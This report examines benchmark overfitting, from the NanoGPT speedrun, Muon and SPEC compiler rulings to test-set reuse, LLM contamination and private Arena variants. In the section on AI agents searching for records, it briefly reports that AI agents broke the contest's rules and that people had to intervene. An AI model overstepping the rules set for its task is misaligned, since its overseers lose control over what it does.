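The two largest recent gains came from stored statistics about text. One record cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds with several changes, including a table of 84.6 million rows for short token sequences. Brunborg then reported 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026. His program uses the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from Moby-Dick, The Merchant of Venice and other texts that appear only a few times in the table's source text, the loss was between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the gain came from more ordinary phrases.

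The hints are a clever way to lower the loss on text, which is the contest's target. A loss of 3.28 originally indicated a model about as good as GPT-2, but a small network with a huge lookup table can reach that loss and may still be worse than GPT-2 at tasks where the table has nothing relevant. The table also draws on about 50 times as much text as the three-minute record of early 2025 used for training. Brunborg's sixfold saving is therefore poor evidence that anyone can now train neural networks in general six times as fast.

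### Joint changes and short runs

Kasimbeg and colleagues criticise the contest for letting entrants change the optimiser and the architecture together, because a record then does not show which change helped. They also criticise its short runs, which can give a misleading picture of how an optimiser would perform in longer ones.

The record list supports the first criticism. One record came from adding skip connections (shortcuts between layers) and doubling the learning rate. Another came from combining new skip connections with a momentum warmup and a limit on output scores, which cut the time from 10.8 to 8.2 minutes. Even when an entrant changes only the optimiser, the result depends on an architecture that earlier entrants chose because it trained quickly with Muon.

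The runs are also short for the model's size. The three-minute record run trained a model of roughly 124 million parameters on 0.73 billion tokens, about six tokens per parameter, or 0.3 times the Chinchilla amount. In controlled comparisons by Wen and colleagues, Muon's lead over its rivals was clearest at the shortest training length they tested, which used more than three times as many tokens per parameter as the record run.

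A newer track of the speedrun addresses the first criticism. It fixes the data and the architecture, so entrants can change only the optimiser, its schedule, the initial weights and related settings. The score is the number of steps to the target loss, regardless of the time per step. This isolates the training algorithm, but the runs are still short and cover only one task.

Retuning alone can also produce a record on this track. In a post listed on Backlist, a contributor reports that better hyperparameters cut Muon's steps to the target from 3,325 to 3,250. Some new methods saved only about 25 steps, a third as many, so how well the baseline is tuned matters here too.

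MLPerf Training addresses this problem with two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use the reference model and optimiser and may adjust only certain hyperparameters. In the open division, they may use a different model or training method as long as it reaches the quality target on the same data. During review, entrants can also declare "hyperparameter borrowing", which means they will rerun their systems with a competitor's settings. This reduces the advantage of the team that tuned best. A closed-division win is therefore easier to interpret than a speedrun record, but it is not evidence for a new optimiser, because everyone must use the prescribed one.

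### The case for the speedrun

The contest has an advantage over most papers on optimisers because entrants cannot choose a weak baseline. Each entry has to beat the best previous one, which many people have already tuned, and anyone can inspect the code. Jordan argues that competition sets the speedrun apart from other idiosyncratic benchmarks, because anyone who thinks a record is weak can post a better one.

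He also responds to the criticism that the methods overfit and will not scale. He agrees that some probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on output scores. But he points out that nobody can prove that a method works at every scale, and offers evidence from one larger size. In October 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the speedrun's recipe matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

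On the small model, the recipe at that point was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model twelve times as large, though the comparison is rough because the large models had to match on HellaSwag and the small ones on loss. The test covers only the first six or seven records, so it provides no evidence about the many tricks that came later.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that most of the progress on the contest's medium track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, came from adopting the small track's methods in essentially one step. It also reports that total gains on the two tracks were similar, though slightly larger on the small model. Because the methods were adopted together, this result does not show which of them worked at the larger size.

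Some of the recipe also worked with a different architecture. In *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, BlinkDL replaced the Transformer with RWKV-7, a recurrent network, and trained it with Muon and Adam. It reached the target loss in 3,200 steps, about as many as the Transformer recipe of November 2024 needed. The data were the same and BlinkDL gave the network its own learning rates, so this is evidence only that the methods transfer between architectures after retuning.

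### Muon's route to large models

Muon had already been transferred from one task to another before it set any language-model record. Jordan traces many of its details to an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Its central idea of replacing a slow matrix calculation with a faster iteration came from a 2024 paper by Bernstein and Newhouse.

The iteration works on the momentum matrix, scaled so that no singular value exceeds one. Each round changes every singular value $s$ to

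$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

After five rounds, a strong direction that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77, and a weak one that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70, so a 50-fold difference nearly disappears. Jordan and his collaborators chose the coefficients to enlarge small values quickly. The values do not converge to exactly one, but this hardly mattered in their experiments.

Moonshot AI's Kimi team added weight decay to Muon before using it in 2025 to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Without weight decay, the weights and the layers' outputs kept growing during long runs until the low-precision number format could no longer represent them well. Speedrun entrants had little reason to notice this because their runs end too soon. When they later added a scheduled form of weight decay to the contest's recipe, it reduced the run time by only 1.3%.

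The second change corrected the size of the updates. If every singular value of a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns equals one, the squares of its entries add up to the smaller of $A$ and $B$. Dividing by the number of entries and taking the square root gives the typical size of an entry:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}$$

The typical entry of an update is 0.031 for a matrix 1,024 wide and 0.008 for one 16,384 wide, so a learning rate that suits the smaller matrix changes each weight of the larger one by only a quarter as much. The Kimi team multiplied each update to an $A \times B$ matrix by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$. This makes the typical entry 0.2 for every matrix, close to what AdamW produces, so a developer can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

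Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the team released later in 2025, needed another fix. Attention layers compute scores that determine how much each token draws on the others. In larger experiments with Muon, these scores grew out of control, which happened less often with AdamW. After each training step, the team checked the largest score and, if it exceeded 100, shrank the weights that produced it. For example, a score of 400 is the product of two quantities, so halving the weights behind each brings it down to 100. With this change, they trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

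The speedrun was unlikely to reveal this fault in the optimiser because, since its fifth record, its recipe has normalised queries and keys before multiplying them. This made the small model train faster, but it also keeps the attention scores within bounds. The Kimi team could not use the same remedy because Kimi K2's attention layers store their keys in compressed form.

Muon's adoption for these and later large models is the strongest evidence in the contest's favour, since a method that worked only on a 124-million-parameter model would not have remained in use on them. But the version that works at scale differs from the one that set the record. Jordan estimated that Muon needed about a third less data than Adam in the contest, while controlled comparisons at 1.2 billion parameters found a much smaller saving. Muon is also one success among nearly 100 records, and nobody appears to have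 tested most of them separately on large models. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements made between July and October 2025 had not been published outside the contest's code.

### AI agents that search for records

The speedrun's short runs and automatic score make it convenient for people and also for AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and decides what to try next. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent received the training script of one record and had to match the next record, either without hints or with hints that ranged from pseudocode to descriptions like those in a research paper. The agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

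Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records were each credited to an agent and a human contributor. One of these agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

The most detailed account is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). In May 2026, the company let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on the optimiser track for about two weeks. They did roughly 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 processor-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck on a single method.

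The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, such as Contra-Muon and SOAP. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. A thorough round of removing components one at a time, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's lead over the human record. A component of a record-setting method may therefore contribute nothing, or even make the result worse.

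Newer models did better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600. These are some of the results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (with Kimi's own software) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 713 | 5.1 |
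| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but finished 122 steps behind it, so the number of experiments does not explain the ranking. Choosing better experiments evidently matters too.

Neither comparison tests whether the resulting optimisers help on another model size or dataset. Prime Intellect guarded against lucky seeds, for example by repeating one configuration 31 times, but repeating runs does not show whether the gains carry over to other settings. Claude's final recipe includes a learning rate of 0.0375 and a lower bound of 0.3825 on the size of updates relative to the weights, and the contest did not test whether such precise values suit any other network.

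Cheap search makes this problem worse than the earlier model of 1,000 methods suggests. Suppose again that no idea is better in general, and that each changes the training time on this one task at random, here with a standard deviation of 0.2%. An agent that keeps the best of 2,000 ideas can expect to save about 0.7%. Now suppose that it tries 100 ideas, keeps the best, builds on it and does this 20 times. The best of 100 saves about 2.5 standard deviations, so the expected total is

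$$20 \times 2.5 \times 0.2\% = 10\%$$

Both searches use 2,000 trials, but the second accumulates 14 times as much specialisation. Repeating the runs with new seeds would confirm the 10% saving, because it is real on this task. Actual searches are less extreme because the effects of different ideas overlap and some ideas help in general. Human entrants also build on one another's records, with fewer trials per round.

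A test on an unseen task would expose the specialisation, and a contest covering several model sizes would partly expose it. OpenRSI, an agent benchmark still in preview, plans a pretraining task with models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters. It allows 18,432 processor-hours per run, more than Prime Intellect's two agents used for all their 10,000 runs. Few teams would have enough compute for 10,000 runs of that size.

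### Gains that depend on scale

Whether a speedrun gain matters for large models depends on how it changes with the amount of computation, $C$. A simple way to describe this is

$$\text{gain}(C) = k\,C^{\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, the method saves the same share of computation at every size. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the gain doubles with every thousandfold increase in computation, and if it is −0.1, the gain halves. A contest at one size measures the gain only at that size, so it cannot show whether the gain grows or shrinks as computation increases.

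*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, used experiments to estimate the benefits, at different scales, of innovations introduced between 2012 and 2023. Most gave roughly the same benefit at every scale, but a few became much more valuable as computation grew, so the overall gain from better algorithms was far larger for big models than for small ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, found no strongly scale-dependent innovations among the speedrun's methods. On this evidence, the contest is a good way to find modest savings but may miss the changes that matter most at the largest scales.

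The follow-up also uses the speedrun to estimate the pace of progress. If the contest's gains up to that point, about 30-fold in total, represent progress since GPT-2 in 2019, they correspond to 1.61 times per year. That is close to the 1.58 times per year that the experiments gave for small models between 2012 and 2023, but the estimates differ more over the years they share. From 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times. The author suspects that overfitting to the contest and methods that don't scale explain part of the difference, but also thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

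Both estimates leave out most of the effect of better data. A rough allowance for it raises the speedrun figure to about 2.2 times per year, closer to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues estimated from published results. That allowance is uncertain because it relies on HellaSwag scores, and the newer training data may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely. Steven Byrnes has raised a related concern that gains on text-completion tests can differ greatly from gains on other benchmarks.

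Anson Ho pointed out a selection effect in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues picked innovations that had proved historically important, and methods that fail on large models rarely become important. Their sample is therefore weak evidence of how often small-scale gains disappear in larger models. The speedrun has the opposite bias, because it keeps whatever works at one small size, including learning-rate adjustments that may help only at that size.

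Brunborg's record shows how easily such a measure can shift. The same seven-year calculation for elapsed time gives progress of 1.8 times per year if the contest record is 39.9 seconds, and 2.4 times if it is 6.7 seconds. The difference comes entirely from one lookup table. The follow-up had already warned that start-up and data loading would take up a larger share of the measured time as runs became shorter, and recommended measuring the amount of computation and training data instead.

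## Benchmark overfitting before large language models

Benchmark-specific tuning was a problem in other fields long before optimiser contests existed. Processor makers, competition entrants and machine-learning researchers all produced scores that rose more than performance outside the benchmark. Some wrote software that exploited knowledge of the benchmark's programs, some used one test set too often, and some compared new methods with weak baselines. Most of these cases date from before 2021, though the rules for processor benchmarks changed again in 2026.

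### Compilers that exploit the benchmark

A processor benchmark measures how fast a computer runs a fixed set of programs. The result also depends on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, so a vendor can raise the score without changing the processor. SPEC, the consortium that publishes the standard processor benchmarks, distributes them as source code, which vendors compile themselves.

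SPEC defines two scores in its rules for the 2017 suites. For the "base" score, a tester compiles every program in a suite with the same options, while for the optional "peak" score, the tester may choose different options for each program. The two scores correspond to a shared setting and per-workload tuning, and SPEC intends the base score for users who don't want to tune each program.

SPEC allows testers to choose compiler options but not to write a compiler that treats the benchmark specially. Testers may not use the names of a benchmark's files or variables in their options, and any method they use must speed up a class of programs larger than the suites. SPEC concedes that it is sometimes hard to separate optimisations that happen to help its benchmarks from those that target only them.

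In February 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with "narrow applicability". The transformation affected xalancbmk, a benchmark program that converts XML documents into formats such as HTML. The ruling appears in a note attached to a server result from the previous year (SPEC, 2023). ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* put the number of results with this note at over 2,500, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put it at more than 2,600. SPEC kept these results in its database for historical reference but refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation.

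In its ruling, SPEC objected that Intel's compiler used knowledge of one program to do something of little use to others. Neither fault would be enough alone. Compiler engineers all know SPEC's programs and may study them for ideas that help other software too. An optimisation may also help only a few programs without anyone having aimed it at a benchmark. AlgoPerf's information-and-action test also treats whether benchmark knowledge was used and whether the result is useful elsewhere as separate questions.

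To gauge the effect, ServeTheHome compared an affected server with one that had a newer, faster processor and a compiler without the optimisation. The server with the newer processor was faster on nine of the ten integer programs and slower on xalancbmk. The servers came from different makers, so the comparison is rough. According to TechRadar, the website Phoronix estimated the gain at 9% for SPEC's speed score and 4% for its throughput score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on ten programs, so making one program $s$ times as fast multiplies the overall score by $s^{1/10}$. Raising the overall score by 4% through one program alone requires making that program about 48% faster. Buyers who run other software do not benefit from that speed-up.

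In May 2026, SPEC released new suites with much more detailed rules (SPEC, 2026). SPEC now bans "benchmark specials". A method counts as a benchmark special if someone shows that SPEC-specific information triggers it, that the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or that the method depends on facts available only from the benchmark. A vendor can clear a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%. If a method meets both the definition and the speedup test, or neither, SPEC considers less decisive evidence, such as whether each built-in constant would also be nearly optimal for some real program. The constants in a formula that secretly stores benchmark answers would probably fail that check.

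The 1.75% condition relies on a measurement instead of an argument about intentions, but it is easy to meet because a vendor could try a method on thousands of programs and report only the one that benefits. The rules also exempt searches for the best compiler options, so testers can still tune those options to the known programs.

SPEC also made specialisation less rewarding. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *SPEC CPU* that the total number of benchmarks rose from 43 to 52 and that more of them now run on several inputs. The integer throughput suite grew from 10 programs to 14, so a 48% speed-up on one program would raise the overall score by 2.8% instead of 4%. The team also rejected programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, and dropped llama.cpp, a language-model program, partly because its portable version spent 95% of its time in one loop, which would have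 been an easy target for tuning.

New programs can also show how far compilers have adapted to old ones. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) reports that a recent version of the gcc compiler scored about 1% lower than an earlier version on the 2017 floating-point throughput suite but 5% higher on the 2026 suite. The researchers suggest that a decade of adaptation had used up the easy gains on the old suite. Those gains may still have been general, since developers can run out of useful improvements to a program without cheating.

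### Repeated use of a test set

Recognising a benchmark takes deliberate work, but people can overfit to a test set just by checking their scores and keeping the changes that improve them. This is called adaptive overfitting.

Even random guessing looks good if enough people try it. Suppose a test has $n$ items with two possible answers each, and $k$ classifiers guess at random. Each one's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the expected accuracy of the best is about

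$$\frac12 + \frac{z_k}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Test items | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.7% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 51.6% |

All of these classifiers would score about 50% on new items. The error shrinks quickly as the test grows and rises only slowly with the number of attempts, so a large test set can remain reliable after a lot of honest selection.

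A test set is much less robust when each attempt uses the scores of earlier ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer for each item. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 4,000 test items, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 52.6%, but the majority vote would score about 61%. On new items it would still score 50%. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error from picking the best submission grows with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, while the error from this attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

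Ordinary data analysis can overfit a holdout set (data set aside for testing), much as submitting random answers can. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes, none related to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from up to 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst used the same holdout to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

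### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to collect new test data after every decision, which few people can afford. Dwork and colleagues instead limited what the analyst could learn from the old data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training set with the same result on the holdout:

1. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, the analyst receives only the training result.
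2. If they differ by more, the analyst receives the holdout result with noise added.

With Thresholdout, an analyst who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the holdout except that the result stands. The method comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. If one example hardly affects the answers, an analyst cannot fit a model to the quirks of individual examples. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer correctly grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size.

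In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the 10,000 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, they used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the experiment.

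The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for leaderboards, is simpler. It shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the practical version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. With 4,000 test items and two submissions that differ in correctness on 5% of them, the margin is about 0.35 percentage points. This prevents a team from collecting the tiny advantages that the voting attack depends on. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most with $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, even if a participant deliberately tries to exploit it.

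The guarantee assumes one account per participant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Someone with 30 accounts could therefore force the organisers to collect about 30 times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

### Baidu and ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge, then the leading contest in image recognition, kept its test labels on a server and allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organisers reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, including more than 40 in five days (ImageNet, 2015). One account could have made about 48 over the whole period. The team apologised for what it called a mistake, and the organisers asked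 it not to submit again for 12 months.

According to The Register (2015), Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. A rough calculation suggests how much of that lead could be due to chance. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.6% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 unrelated models of equal quality would look about 0.18 points better than it really was, compared with Baidu's lead over Google of about 0.22 points. Chance affects similar models in mostly the same way, so picking the best of Baidu's variants probably gained less than 0.18 points.

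That estimate covers only the final selection. The organisers also pointed out that a team with so many scores can use the test data to decide which ideas to develop. Nobody can calculate that advantage without knowing what the team would otherwise have done.

### Progress that disappears when baselines are tuned

Even with a clean test set, a comparison is unfair if researchers tuned the older method less carefully than the new one. The optimiser disputes of 2017 to 2022 had close parallels in other areas of machine learning, where researchers retested years of reported progress.

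Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. They used the same automatic program to tune the LSTM, from 1997, and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one found by automated search. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. The retuned models each have about 24 million parameters.

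| Design | Earlier published result | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three improved, and the LSTM went from last to first. Part of its gain came from newer regularisation methods, which the 2014 LSTM in the first column lacked and which other researchers had already used to narrow the gap. Still, a reader of the original papers would have credited the new designs with an advantage that came from regularisation and tuning. The LSTM also set a record on a second dataset, WikiText-2, but not on a third task, predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time.

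In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural methods for recommender systems from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then tuned simple alternatives on the same data, such as recommending items that similar users had liked. These alternatives often beat six of the seven neural methods. The remaining one beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

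Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the neural methods with their inventors' settings and tuned the simple methods themselves, which could favour the simple ones. But the inventors had chosen those settings for the same datasets, so the neural methods were not at an obvious disadvantage. In some of the published code, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also found that the inventors had chosen how long to train by looking at test results. The same paper can therefore use weak baselines and overuse a test set.

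In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested more than a dozen methods for training a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can search for pictures of the same bird species or car model. According to published figures, accuracy on some datasets had more than doubled since the contrastive loss of 2006. But newer methods had often used stronger networks than the older methods they were compared with, and many papers had reported the best test score reached at any point in training.

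Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and image processing. They tuned each one over 50 rounds using only training data, then trained it ten times with the best settings. On the bird dataset, the nearest image was of the right species about 68% of the time with the 2006 method, and between about 63% and 68% with the others. Most of the apparent progress since 2006 had come from better networks and looser evaluation.

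These three studies show that readers could not tell from the published comparisons whether a method was better or only better tuned. They don't show that all progress in their fields was false. Language models, for example, improved greatly after 2017, mostly with a different design, the Transformer.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been reporting results on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for years, so adaptive overfitting seemed likely. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with about 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran dozens of existing models on them without retraining. These are some of the accuracies:

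| Dataset and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network trained with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model scored lower on the new tests than on the originals, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The newest models lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if years of reusing the original tests had inflated the scores, because their designers had seen the most feedback from those tests. Across all the models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test.

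Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. Small changes in how they chose images had large effects on accuracy. They had asked crowd workers whether each picture showed the object in its label, and when they kept only the pictures with the most agreement, average ImageNet accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test instead of about 12 points lower.

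*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the drop to a statistical bias. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who approved the label, but they estimated each image's share from only a handful of workers, so the estimates were noisy. Suppose, for example, that 90% of people would approve a clear image and 60% an ambiguous one, and that eight out of ten workers approve a particular image. If the image comes from an original pool in which 80% of images are clear, its expected true approval rate is 86%. If it comes from a new pool in which only 40% are clear, the expected rate is 75%, so the new image is probably harder than an original image with the same rating.

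After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. Adaptive overfitting may explain some of that remainder, but so may other differences between the image collections.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected better labels for the existing ImageNet validation images, many of which show several objects. Recent models had gained much less on the new labels than on the old ones, apparently because they had learned some quirks of the original labelling process. Repeating that process for a new test set can leave this kind of overfitting undetected, because the new labels may have the same quirks.

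### Kaggle competitions

Competitions on the website Kaggle already provide the data needed to check for overfitting. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout the contest, and a private part determines the final ranking. Overfitting to the public part would make public scores better than private ones.

Blum and Hardt looked for overfitting in one photo-quality contest, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, by an amount that chance could explain. When they recalculated the leaderboard with their Ladder algorithm, only a few of the top ten changed places.

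In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) extended the comparison to more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial adaptive overfitting. The larger gaps mostly occurred where the test set was small or the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. Hardt, one of the researchers, had taken the danger of overfitting seriously enough to help develop the reusable holdout and the Ladder.

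Researchers have proposed several reasons why test sets last longer than the theory suggests:

- **Cautious use.** Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.
- **Similar models.** Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) observed that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so luck affects them alike. On 10,000 items, the difference between two unrelated models with 90% accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 4% of the items, it is 0.20 points, about what unrelated models would have on a test set four times as large.
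- **Many classes.** Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) showed that scores are harder to exploit when each item has many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000 classes.

All three depend on how people happen to use the test or on the kind of task. They offer no protection on a small test set or against someone who deliberately attacks the leaderboard.

### What a new test set can detect

The replications test for overuse of a test set, and found much less of it on large, popular benchmarks than many people had feared. They don't test for weak baselines. The 2014 LSTM and the newer designs would probably have ranked in the same order on fresh text, because the LSTM would still have been poorly tuned. A ranking can therefore hold on new data and still reflect how much effort went into tuning each model.

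Testing on new images would not expose code that recognises the benchmark. A program that identifies the workload by its fingerprint and loads a learning rate stored for it may still train a good network, which will classify new photographs as accurately as old ones.

The same limit applies to optimisers tuned honestly to one workload. Recht and colleagues changed the test images but kept the classes, the training data and the trained models. Their results are evidence that the gains on ImageNet were real for that task, but they provide little evidence about whether an optimiser's settings would suit speech recognition.

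Evidence from other image-recognition tasks is less reassuring. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took networks with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% and trained them further on six practical tasks, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On several tasks, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

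## Benchmark overfitting in language-model and agent leaderboards

Developers train language models on text from the public web, which also contains most benchmarks. The training data can therefore include the test questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Older ways of inflating scores have also returned. Companies test many versions of a model and publish the best result, and teams tune the software around a model to a single benchmark.

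### Contamination

GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked how much of the progress on it came from memorisation. They built a new test that resembled the old one as closely as possible, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

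Zhang and colleagues had annotators read three GSM8k problems and write a new one of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The final test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was no harder. Annotators who tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8k problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

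Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models did worse, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. The models with the largest drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

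A small drop does not prove that a model's training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed the test questions from that model's data alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions. If so, contamination distorts scores most on questions that a model could not otherwise solve, so it is a bigger problem for difficult benchmarks than for easy ones.

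All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*, using new questions that are easy for people, many of them about images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Memorised answers cannot explain those scores, because the questions had never been published.

The same models sometimes failed on a slightly altered version of a question they had just answered correctly, so a single failure on a reworded public question is weak evidence of memorisation. A lower average score on new questions than on equally difficult published ones is better evidence, and GSM1k measured this difference.

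### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If one model leads another by $d$ points, its predicted chance of winning a vote between them is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of the votes.

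Visitors to the Arena keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed test for developers to memorise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could still overfit to it. They analysed two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They also asked anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

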